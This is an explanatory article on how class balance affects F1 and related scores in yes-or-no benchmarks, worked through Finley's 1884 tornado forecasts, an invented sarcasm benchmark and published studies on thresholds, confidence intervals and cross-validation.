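# F1 scores and class balance in yes-or-no benchmarks

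## How yes-or-no benchmarks are scored

A yes-or-no benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a machine detects something, such as sarcasm in a comment, a security flaw in a program's function, or a research paper that belongs in a review. Items that the machine should label yes form the positive class, which is usually the rarer one. Researchers compare the machine's labels with the right answers and condense the results into a score, very often F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positives that the machine finds with the share of its yes answers that are right. It also depends on class balance, the proportion of positive to negative items in the test set, so the same machine can get a different score when that proportion changes.

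F1 and its alternatives are all calculated from the same four counts. A set of American tornado forecasts from 1884 is a convenient example because tornadoes are rare and several of the scores now in use were developed in response to those forecasts.

### Finley's table

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each one stated whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, pooled the results for March, April and May into a single table. (Finley printed no such table himself, and Murphy corrected an apparent error in one of his totals.)

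| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The 28 hits are true positives (TP), the 72 false alarms are false positives (FP), the 23 misses are false negatives (FN), and the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado are true negatives (TN). Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly positive, (TP + FN) / all, which is 51 in 2,803, or 1.8 per cent. The flag rate is the share that the forecaster labels positive, (TP + FP) / all, which is 3.6 per cent here. Finley therefore forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred.

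The right answers in the table are a little doubtful. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period, and he conceded that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the whole area. Some of the 72 forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Accuracy when positives are rare

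Finley judged his forecasts by accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, or (TP + TN) / all. He was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who announced "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times. That accuracy of 98.2 per cent requires no study of the weather. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, also found a letter in *Science* from that August, signed only "G.", whose writer said an "ignoramus" could score at least 95 per cent this way.

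A rule that gives every item the same label is a constant answer. Never forecasting a tornado is one such rule, and its accuracy is 98.2 per cent, compared with Finley's 96.6. Relative to that rule, Finley gained 28 correct forecasts (his hits) and lost 72 (his false alarms), and the net loss of 44 accounts for the whole difference. Accuracy is an average over all cases, and the 51 tornadoes were only 1.8 per cent of them, so catching every tornado rather than none would change accuracy by less than two percentage points. Finley's monthly accuracy therefore reflected little of his performance on tornadoes. In March, only 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts were right, and his accuracy was 94.3 per cent. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of his 10 tornado forecasts were right, and his accuracy was 98.6 per cent.

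Accuracy can still mislead when positives are rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a test set with 1 per cent positives, on which a rule that never answers yes has an accuracy of 0.990. In 1888, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle credited Finley with a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

### Rates and the scores built from them

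The usual solution is to consider occasions with and without a tornado separately. Recall is the share of actual positives (TP + FN, the 51 tornadoes) that the forecaster catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives (FP + TN, the 2,752 occasions without a tornado) that he wrongly flags. Precision is the share of the cases he flagged that were actually positive.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Never "tornado" |
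|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.549 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.026 | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.280 | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.371 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | average of F1 for "yes" and F1 for "no" | 0.677 | 0.495 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + TN / (TN + FP)) / 2 | 0.761 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | recall − false-positive rate | 0.523 | 0 |

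Finley's tornado forecasts had a low false-positive rate but also low precision. He raised a false alarm on only 2.6 per cent of the occasions without a tornado, yet 72 per cent of his tornado forecasts were wrong. Both percentages count the same 72 false alarms. There were 54 times as many occasions without a tornado as with one, so false alarms on a small share of the occasions without a tornado outnumbered correct forecasts on a large share of the occasions with one.

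F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the count formula in the table. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values. Someone who forecast a tornado every time would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.018. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51, while the harmonic mean is 0.036.

Plain F1 covers only the positive class. Macro-F1 averages it with a second F1 that reverses the roles of the classes, so that the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts count as hits. Finley's second F1 is 0.983, and averaging it with 0.371 gives 0.677. Macro-F1 thus includes the true negatives, but never forecasting a tornado still scores 0.495 because the "no tornado" class is easy. Balanced accuracy gives tornado days and other days equal weight, however many there are of each, and a constant answer always scores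 0.5. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a constant answer scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

### Gilbert's ratio and Peirce's score

Gilbert's first remedy, in 1884, was to leave out the correct negatives. His ratio, TP / (TP + FP + FN), is the number of occasions on which a tornado was both forecast and observed, divided by the number on which it was forecast, observed, or both. For Finley's forecasts, that is 28 out of 123, or 0.228. Murphy notes that forecasters later reinvented the ratio at least twice, as the threat score and the critical success index.

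Gilbert's score can also be calculated from F1. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives the conversion as F1 / (2 − F1), which here is 0.371 / 1.629 = 0.228. Each score rises whenever the other does, so they always rank competing forecasters in the same order. Gilbert's is easier to interpret because it is a proportion of cases, while F1 is an average of two proportions with different denominators.

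Gilbert recognized a weakness in his ratio, which could be larger or smaller depending on whether the event was common or rare. When applied to the "no tornado" forecasts, the same ratio is 0.966. He therefore worked out how many hits a forecaster would get by luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of his ratio, which lowered Finley's score only slightly, to 0.216. Finley did have skill, since he got about 15 times as many hits as expected by chance, even though always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate. F1 has no such correction. A random guesser's F1 varies from one table to the next, so, as Ebert and Milne point out, the same F1 may be better than chance on one set of data and worse than chance on another.

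The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce published a different answer in *Science* that November. He imagined an infallible forecaster making a share i of the forecasts and someone who knows nothing making the rest, predicting a tornado at random a share q of the time. Their combined recall is i + (1 − i)q, because the infallible forecaster catches every tornado in the first group and the guesser catches a fraction q of the others. Only the guesser raises false alarms, so the false-positive rate is (1 − i)q. Recall minus the false-positive rate is therefore i. For Finley's forecasts, this is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, as if he had known the truth 52 per cent of the time and guessed the rest. W. J. Youden arrived at the same formula in 1950 for medical tests, and machine learning researchers usually call it by his name.

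Ebert and Milne hold that Peirce's score is the only one in the forecasting literature fit for rare and severe events, partly because of how it weights errors. Each miss takes 1/51 off Finley's score and each false alarm takes off 1/2,752, so one miss lowers the score as much as about 54 false alarms. F1 weights the two errors equally, so a forecaster with 28 hits, 23 false alarms and 72 misses would get the same F1 as Finley, 0.371. There is a good argument for penalizing misses more heavily in forecasts of tornadoes and avalanches, where a missed warning can kill, but it does not apply to a task in which a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

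The same weighting has a drawback when events are rare. Correct negatives then dominate, and Peirce's score (Youden's J) drifts towards plain recall, as *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian weather and climate research group CAWCR, shows. Suppose Finley had raised 272 false alarms instead of 72, with the same hits and misses on tornado days. His precision would drop from 0.28 to 0.09, and his F1 from 0.371 to 0.160. J would fall only from 0.523 to 0.450, which understates how much worse the warnings would be for anyone who had to act on them.

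### Why F1 leaves out true negatives

F1 came from document retrieval, the task of searching a collection for texts that answer a query. It was not derived from Gilbert's ratio, although each can be calculated from the other. Its source is *Evaluation*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979). Van Rijsbergen compared two overlapping sets, the documents relevant to the query and the documents the system retrieved. To measure how badly the sets matched, he counted the documents in only one set and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. In Finley's terms, that is (72 + 23) / (51 + 100), or 0.629. F1 is one minus this value.

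The true negatives in this setting are the irrelevant documents that the system correctly left out. There may be millions of them, and often nobody knows how many. As Christen and colleagues explain, adding more irrelevant documents that the system correctly ignores should not make its search look better, and it does not change precision, recall or F1. Likewise, deleting 2,000 of the correct "no tornado" forecasts from Finley's table lowers his accuracy from 96.6 to 88.2 per cent and J from 0.523 to 0.453, but leaves F1 unchanged.

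Van Rijsbergen did consider the false-positive rate, which retrieval researchers call fallout. Some of them, Ebert and Milne note, had argued in the 1960s for recall minus fallout, which is Peirce's score once more. Van Rijsbergen himself saw little reason to prefer fallout to precision. In a large collection nearly everything is irrelevant, so the denominator of fallout is almost the size of the collection itself. When two systems search the same collection that denominator is the same for both, only the number of irrelevant documents retrieved still matters, and precision covers that already. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rests on the collection staying fixed. For comparisons between collections he added a warning: relevant documents might make up a smaller proportion of one than of the other and so be harder to find, and one would then have to allow for that proportion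 or use fallout after all. He even gave the formula that links them. With prevalence written as G (he called it generality),

precision = recall × G / (recall × G + false-positive rate × (1 − G)).

Finley's recall, false-positive rate and prevalence, put into the right-hand side, return his precision of 0.28. Prevalence enters F1 through this term.

The case for the harmonic mean was weaker. Van Rijsbergen assumed that users will give up precision for more recall, but less willingly the more precision they have already given up. Christen and colleagues reply that other averages, such as the geometric mean, fit that assumption equally well, and they consider the choice arbitrary. When the measure moved into information extraction (pulling structured facts out of text) at a 1992 conference, it apparently got its name because someone mistook a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for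 its definition. It then spread through language processing and machine learning, often with no stated reason beyond custom. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, ranks it among the most common single-number measures in those fields but considers it unsuitable for most of its uses.

His complaint is strongest when the negatives matter in their own right. Christen and colleagues compare two classifiers on 300 positive and 700 negative cases. The first wrongly flags 100 negatives and the second only 12, but the first also finds more of the positives, so both have an F1 of 0.769. If the positives are cancer patients, the first classifier wrongly flags 88 more healthy people than the second, and a reader couldn't tell this from F1 alone.

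A benchmark resembles that medical case more than it resembles a library. Researchers collected and labelled its negatives, so they know exactly how many there are, and the machine could have got any of them wrong. If nine items in ten are negative, we can conclude little about the machine from a score that leaves out all the negatives it got right.

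## An invented benchmark with 900 negatives and 100 positives

Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 correctly labelled online comments, of which 100 are sarcastic and 900 are not. Sarcasm is the positive class, so prevalence is 10 per cent. Model A flags 260 comments as sarcastic, and 80 of them are. Its recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and its false-positive rate is 180/900, or 0.20, so it classifies 80 per cent of each class correctly. But its precision is only 80/260, or 0.31, and its F1 is 160 / (160 + 180 + 20), or 0.444.

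If the same model is given 500 sarcastic and 500 ordinary comments, picked at random from the same two groups, it should again catch 80 per cent of the sarcastic ones and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others. That gives 400 hits, 100 misses and 100 false alarms, so its F1 rises to 800/1,000, or 0.80. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably call the task hard in the first case and nearly solved in the second.

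### F1 at any prevalence

Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. A test set of N items has πN positives, of which the machine catches πrN and misses π(1 − r)N. It has (1 − π)N negatives, of which the machine wrongly flags (1 − π)fN. Put these into the count formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and N cancels:

F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)f)

The first and last terms of the denominator add up to the flag rate, and the middle term is the prevalence. At 10 per cent prevalence, model A's F1 is 0.16 / (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.18), or 0.444 again. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) has an equivalent formula that uses the medical terms sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

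Dividing top and bottom by π shows more clearly where the class mix comes in:

F1 = 2r / (r + 1 + f × (1 − π)/π)

Prevalence now appears only in (1 − π)/π, the number of negatives per positive, which multiplies the false-positive rate. This ratio is nine in the invented benchmark and one in the equal version. If it were 99, model A's F1 would be 0.07. A model with no false positives would have the same F1, 2r / (1 + r), at any class balance. The higher a model's false-positive rate, the more its F1 changes with the balance. With equal classes, the formula becomes 2r / (r + 1 + f), which *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) lists as the "skew-insensitive" version of F1.

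All this assumes that r and f stay the same when the mix changes. Apart from chance variation, they do if the new test set draws its positives and negatives at random from the same two groups, but they may change if the new negatives are harder or if someone retrains the model for the new mix. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) considers a classifier whose recall and false-positive rate both fall as positives become rarer. The lower false-positive rate partly offsets the extra negatives, but the paper concludes that F1 still falls.

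The formula can also be solved for the false-positive rate. If a paper gives prevalence (π), recall (r) and F1, the false-positive rate is (2πr/F1 − πr − π) / (1 − π), and a reader can use it to calculate the same machine's F1 at any other prevalence. F1 and prevalence alone are not enough, because many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give the same F1.

### Ties and reversals

Model B flags far fewer comments than model A. It flags 80 and is right about 40 of them, so its recall is 0.40 and its false-positive rate is 0.044. Its F1 is 80 / (80 + 40 + 60), or 0.444, the same as model A's. But A finds twice as many of the sarcastic comments and raises more than four times as many false alarms. Their balanced accuracy differs, at 0.80 for A and 0.68 for B.

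The two models tie because both make 2.5 errors per hit, counting misses and false alarms together. Model A makes 200 errors for 80 hits, and model B makes 100 for 40. Dividing the top and bottom of the count formula by the number of hits gives F1 = 2 / (2 + errors per hit), so F1 depends only on that ratio. An F1 of 0.50 always means two errors per hit, and 0.80 means one error for every two hits.

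Model C has the same 40 hits as B but only 20 false alarms. Together with its 60 misses, that makes two errors per hit and an F1 of 0.50, which is higher than model A's on this benchmark. With equal classes, C's F1 would be 0.56, well below A's 0.80.

| Positives in the test set | Model A | Model B | Model C | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 5 per cent | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
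| 10 per cent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 20 per cent | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 50 per cent | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Models A and C swap ranks at a prevalence of about 13.5 per cent. C would rank first on a benchmark with 12 per cent positives and A would rank first on one with 15 per cent, and neither ranking would be a mistake.

Class balance changes how much recall a model must gain to make up for extra false alarms. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) plots recall against the false-positive rate. Models with equal F1 lie on a straight line whose slope depends on prevalence. At 10 per cent positives, a model needs three more percentage points of recall for each extra point of false-positive rate to match model C's F1. With equal classes, it needs only 0.4. Model A has 40 points more recall than C and about 18 points more false-positive rate, or 2.25 points of recall for each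 point of false-positive rate. That is too little to match C's F1 at 10 per cent positives, but far more than enough with equal classes.

A real contest shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz rescored the entries to a 2017 competition in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organizers ranked the systems by average recall, and two tied for first. One of these winners had a macro-F1 of 65.4 on the actual tweets, behind two lower-placed systems with 66.0. When Opitz reweighted the results as if all three classes were equally common, the winner moved ahead of both, with 67.7 against 67.5 and 67.3. Gaps this small may well be luck, but the systems' answers were the same in both calculations, so the change in order came from the class weights alone.

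### Constant answers and coin flips

A rule that always answers yes has a recall and a false-positive rate of 1, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of positives. That is 0.18 on the invented benchmark and 0.67 with equal classes. Guessing yes at random half the time scores 0.17 on the invented benchmark and 0.50 with equal classes. Always answering no scores 0, as in the tornado example, or has an undefined F1 if it is calculated from precision.

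An F1 of 0.60 is therefore respectable when 10 per cent of the examples are positive, but when half are positive it is worse than the 0.67 a model would get by answering yes to everything. A model that scores below 0.67 may still have learned something. With equal classes, models B and C score only 0.55 and 0.56 because they miss so many positives, yet B is nine times as likely to flag a sarcastic comment as an ordinary one, and C is eighteen times as likely.

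The choice of positive class can affect F1 even more than the class balance does. If "not sarcastic" is the positive class, 90 per cent of the invented benchmark is positive, and a rule that labels every comment "not sarcastic" has an F1 of 0.95. Model A, with the same answers as before, scores 0.88.

Class imbalance can make F1 scores confusing. *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean* (Pirozelli, José and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell if a question was answerable from a given text. It treated questions that student annotators had rated as meaningless as unanswerable, leaving 179 answerable and 19 unanswerable questions in the test set. Calling every question answerable scored 85.84 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 87.37 on the English version. The paper reports both figures as F1 and presents the difference as a small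 gain over the baseline.

The two figures do not seem to be the same measure. With "answerable" as the positive class, the constant answer's F1 would be 358/377, or 95.0. Its printed score of 85.84 fits, to within rounding, an average of the two classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. The model's 87.37 fits accuracy, at 173 right answers out of 198. If it is accuracy, the model did worse than the constant answer, which gets 179 out of 198 right, or 90.4.

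The paper also reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo called only eight questions unanswerable. Given its total of 173 correct answers, only one of those eight can have been right, while eight random picks would include 0.8 unanswerable questions on average. With "unanswerable" as the positive class, the model's F1 would be 2/27, or 0.07, against 0.18 for a rule that called every question unanswerable. So the model scored in the high eighties with almost no ability to identify unanswerable questions. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that the smaller models they had trained labelled nearly every question answerable, and they called for a larger dataset.

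### Choosing the cut-off

Many classifiers assign each item a number and answer yes if it is above a chosen cut-off. Models A and C could be the same classifier with two cut-offs, a strict one that flags 60 comments and a lenient one that flags the same 60 plus 200 more, 40 of them sarcastic. If so, the reversal between them doesn't reflect a difference in how well they recognize sarcasm.

Loosening the cut-off raises F1 only if the share of positives among the newly flagged items is more than half the current F1. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of positives. Flagging one more item adds 1 to the denominator and, if the item has a probability s of being positive, an average of 2s to the numerator. The fraction therefore rises only if 2s is larger than the current F1. Model C's F1 is 0.50, so the extra 200 comments would have to be more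 than 25 per cent sarcastic to raise it. Only 20 per cent are, so F1 falls. With equal classes, the same loosening adds 200 sarcastic comments and about 89 ordinary ones. Those are 69 per cent sarcastic, far above the 28 per cent needed when C's F1 is 0.56, so F1 rises.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, in general, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. This holds only if the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that about 30 per cent of the items it rates at 0.3 really are positive. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5, and on a hard task it is much lower. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.40 should say yes to any item with at least a 20 per cent chance of being positive, so among the items rated right at 20 per cent, about four in five of its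 yes answers will be wrong.

The right label for an item therefore depends on the rest of the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive should get a yes if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the cut-off is about 0.33, so the same item should get a no.

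The rule gives an odd result when a classifier has no information and assigns every item the same probability. The classifier can then only flag a random share q of the items, for an F1 of about 2πq / (q + π). This grows with q, so the best policy is to flag everything, however rare the positives are. Someone using the same classifier to maximize accuracy would flag nothing.

Lipton and colleagues ran into this behaviour when they assigned subject headings to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. They set a separate cut-off for each heading to maximize the average F1 over all headings. For some rare headings, their model had lost the informative words, so the best F1 it could reach was close to zero, and so was the cut-off. For "Platypus", the best F1 was 0.00047 and the cut-off was 0.00023. The system attached headings of this sort to more than a third of the test articles. The low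 F1 would have revealed the problem on a benchmark with a single yes-or-no question, but here it was averaged with thousands of others, so nobody would notice without looking at the predictions.

Tuning can also change a score considerably without changing what the classifier has learned. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) used an artificial, very unbalanced dataset on which the highest possible F1 was 67.5 per cent. The best classifier reached 58.0 per cent with its default cut-off, and tuning brought two of the methods up to the maximum. A nine-point gap between a tuned system and an untuned one could therefore come entirely from the tuning.

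Researchers usually find the cut-off by trial on labelled data, which is risky when positives are rare. The best policy for a classifier with no information is to flag everything, but if its top-rated item happens to be positive, flagging only that item can look better on the tuning data. Lipton and colleagues calculate that with 1 per cent positives, this danger persists until the tuning set has roughly 10,000 items. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the value. Lin and Lin also describe overfitting as a known problem when researchers tune cut-offs directly for F1 on rare labels, in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*.

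### Few positives, unsteady scores

So far we have treated the rates as exact, but a test set gives only estimates. The standard error of recall, its typical distance from the value we would get with unlimited positives, is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is recall and n is the number of positives. For model A, with recall of 0.80 on 100 positives, it is 0.04. A benchmark of 100 comments in the same proportions has only 10 positives, which raises the standard error to 0.13. Two standard errors either side of 0.80 would then run from 0.55 to beyond 1. The false-positive rate on the full benchmark has a standard error of only 0.013 because it is estimated from 900 negatives.

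F1 counts both false positives and false negatives. Its uncertainty is easiest to estimate from Gilbert's ratio, because the usual statistics for proportions apply to that ratio and the result converts directly to F1. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) gives the variance of F1 as F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / 2n, where n is the number of items that are positive, flagged or both. For model A, n is 280 and the standard error is 0.033. For model C, n is 120 and the standard error is 0.048. Correctly cleared comments do not count towards n, so adding 10,000 easy negatives would enlarge the benchmark without making F1 more certain.

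C's lead over A, 0.50 to 0.444, is about one standard error of the difference if the two models were tested on separate data. On a shared test set their errors are related, so a proper comparison has to match their answers item by item. The methods that Lam and colleagues compare are for a single score and don't cover such paired comparisons.

The study tested four ways of putting a 95 per cent confidence interval around F1. The Clopper–Pearson method finds exact binomial limits for Gilbert's ratio and converts them to F1. The Wald interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the observed F1. The Wilson direct method keeps every possible true F1 that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that would apply if that value were true. The Wilson indirect method does the same for Gilbert's ratio and then converts the limits to F1. The table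 shows how often each method's interval contained the true F1 in a million simulated test sets of 25 items, with half the items positive and precision and recall both 0.80. The last column shows the methods applied to a real test.

| Method | Intervals containing the true F1 (target 95 per cent) | Interval for an observed F1 of 0.740 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6 per cent | 0.665 to 0.805 |
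| Wald | 90.5 per cent | 0.674 to 0.807 |
| Wilson direct | 94.9 per cent | 0.664 to 0.799 |
| Wilson indirect | 95.2 per cent | 0.669 to 0.801 |

Wald intervals are too narrow on small tests, and in this simulation 23 per cent of them extended outside the possible range. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. Both Wilson methods come close to the target, and with 500 items or more the four methods hardly differ. None of the simulations had rare positives (prevalence was 50 or 80 per cent), but n is the size that matters, and a benchmark of 1,000 items with 1 per cent positives can easily have an n of 25.

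The real test was to find the 87 suggestions among 833 posts on a software forum. BERT, a language model from 2018, found 77 of them and wrongly flagged 44 other posts. Even with 87 positives, the interval is about 0.13 wide, more than twice the gap between models A and C. Suggestions made up 10 per cent of the test set but half of the validation set, which Lam and colleagues used to pick the best version of the model. With the same recall and false-positive rate as on the test set, BERT would have an F1 of 0.91 at the validation set's mix.

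Having few positives causes a further problem when researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into several parts, called folds, and test a model on each fold after training it on the others. They then have to combine the results into one F1 score. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that researchers do this in three different ways and often don't report which one they used. Their example is a text classifier tested on 1,504 items, 15 of them positive.

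| Fold | Positives | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69 per cent. Averaging precision and recall first, then computing F1 from those averages, gives 73 per cent. Pooling the counts across folds gives 14 hits, 19 false alarms and one miss, for an F1 of 58 per cent. Thirteen of the 19 false alarms fell in the third fold. Pooling counts each of them the same as any other error, but averaging over folds limits their effect to a quarter of the score. With folds of equal size, accuracy is the same whether it is averaged or pooled.

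The problem is worse when the classifier flags nothing in one of the folds. In a second example, the classifier found 10 of 16 positives with no false alarms, but answered no to every item in one fold. Pooling the folds gave an F1 of 77 per cent. Averaging gave 67 per cent with that fold scored as zero and 89 per cent with it left out, and some software does one or the other without a warning. Forman and Scholz then ran a million simulations of a classifier with a true F1 of 80 per cent and found that only the pooled calculation was nearly free of bias. They point out that scoring such folds as zero steers research towards methods that raise more false alarms, because those methods rarely flag nothing in a fold. The same choice comes up whenever a benchmark reports one F1 for several small topics or languages.

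### The case for F1

Most of these objections come from wanting to measure the model by itself, but someone who has to use it may want a score that reflects the class balance they face. For example, a moderator might have to read every comment that model A flags on a site where 10 per cent of comments are sarcastic. She would read 260 comments to find 80 sarcastic ones, so more than two in three flags would be wrong, and the low F1 reflects this. If she had chosen the model for its F1 of 0.80 at equal classes, where its precision is also 0.80, she would have expected only one flag in five to be wrong.

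Scores that ignore prevalence don't reflect how many false alarms the moderator would face per hit. If sarcasm made up only 1 per cent of comments, model A would give her about 25 false alarms per hit. Its F1 would be 0.07, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.80. On the original site, she might also be right to prefer model C, which would have her read 60 comments to find 40 sarcastic ones, if she can accept missing 60 of the 100 sarcastic comments.

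This defence holds only if the rare class is the only one that matters, the two kinds of error are about equally bad, and the test set has the same mix of positives and negatives as the data the classifier will meet in use. The first two conditions are needed because F1 ignores true negatives and weights both kinds of error equally. If misses matter four times as much as false alarms, the related F2 score is the right one, according to the weights given in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024). On the invented benchmark, still with 900 negatives and 100 positives, F2 ranks A ahead of C, 0.61 to 0.43.

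The third condition is the easiest to check, and Opitz recommends starting there, by asking how the classes in the data compare with those expected in use. When that is uncertain, he sees more reason to choose a score that weights the classes equally. Few organizers seem to do this. He judged that only 10.9 per cent of 42 overview papers for recent language-processing competitions gave a sensible argument for their metric, while 73.8 per cent gave none or merely appealed to custom.

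Being unbalanced is not enough for a test set to meet the condition. If 2 per cent of the comments on the moderator's site were sarcastic, model A's F1 there would be 0.14. The benchmark's 0.444 would then be too high an estimate for her site, though closer than the 0.80 from equal classes.

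## Balancing and rescoring the invented benchmark

The invented benchmark has nine ordinary comments for every sarcastic one. A researcher who wants the two classes to count equally can discard most of the ordinary comments, give each of them less weight, replace them with close imitations of the sarcastic ones, or show the model one comment of each kind and ask which is sarcastic. Only the imitations and the paired questions change what the model has to do, so they can change its score for reasons unrelated to class balance.

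### Discarding and reweighting negatives

The simplest balanced version keeps all 100 sarcastic comments and 100 ordinary ones picked at random. Model A's recall (0.80) and false-positive rate (0.20) stay the same on average, so its F1 is again about 0.80.

The smaller set contains no new positives, so recall is as uncertain as before, with a standard error of 0.04. Cutting the negatives from 900 to 100 triples the standard error of the false-positive rate, from 0.013 to 0.040. This is a bigger problem for a model that rarely raises false alarms. Model C wrongly flags 20 of the 900 ordinary comments. A random draw of 100 would include about two of those on average, but roughly one draw in eleven would include none, and C would then appear to raise no false alarms.

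A researcher can avoid this by keeping all 900 ordinary comments and counting each as one ninth of a comment. Model A's 180 false alarms then count as 20, and its F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 20), or 0.80. The false-positive rate still comes from 900 comments, so its standard error stays at 0.013. Opitz calls this reweighting prevalence calibration and shows that it turns accuracy into the average of the class recalls, which is balanced accuracy in a yes-or-no task. Model B labels 900 of the 1,000 comments correctly, so its accuracy is 0.90 before reweighting and 0.68 after.

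Counting each sarcastic comment nine times would give the same scores, but it can cause software to understate margins of error. The software would calculate a standard error of 0.013 for recall from the 900 copies, when the correct figure, based on the 100 distinct comments, is 0.04.

Discarding negatives makes sense when every test item costs money to label or run. If the budget covers 200 comments, model A's balanced accuracy would have a standard error of 0.028 with an even split. With 20 sarcastic and 180 ordinary comments, the standard error would be 0.047, because recall measured on only 20 positives is very uncertain.

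### Near-identical negatives

A researcher could find or write an ordinary comment to pair with each sarcastic one, differing from it by only a few words, instead of drawing ordinary comments at random. Some benchmarks of vulnerable code similarly pair a flawed function with its repaired version. A model then can't succeed by recognizing topics or lengths that go with sarcasm, because both comments in a pair share them. However, the false-positive rate will usually rise.

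The false-positive rate is an average over the negatives in the test set. Suppose 90 of the 900 ordinary comments look very much like sarcasm, such as sincere praise in exaggerated terms, and 54 of model A's 180 false alarms fall on them. Model A then flags 60 per cent of these lookalikes but only 16 per cent of the other 810 comments. In a balanced version whose negatives were all lookalikes, its false-positive rate would be 0.60, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Its F1 would be 0.67, the same as for always answering yes. If the lookalikes were so close to sarcasm that model A flagged 80 per cent of them, the same share as of the sarcastic comments, its F1 would be 0.62, which is worse than always answering yes.

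A low score of this kind is useful evidence that a model relies on something that merely accompanies sarcasm, but it is a poor estimate of how the model would do on a site where only one ordinary comment in ten is a lookalike.

### Choosing between two comments

When the model has to say which of two comments is the sarcastic one, neither prevalence nor the cut-off affects its score. A coin flip is right half the time. Suppose the model gives every comment a number and picks the comment with the higher one. Its accuracy on randomly drawn pairs then equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a name that comes from wartime radar.)

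We can see why by setting the cut-off at the score of one ordinary comment. Recall is then the share of sarcastic comments that score higher, which is also the share of pairs containing that ordinary comment in which the model picks correctly. Lowering the cut-off past the comment raises the false-positive rate by 1/900, which adds a strip 1/900 wide and as tall as the recall to the area under the curve. The 900 strips make up the whole area, which therefore equals the share of correct choices over all 90,000 possible pairs. A tie counts as half a correct choice, as in the formula Baygin and colleagues give.

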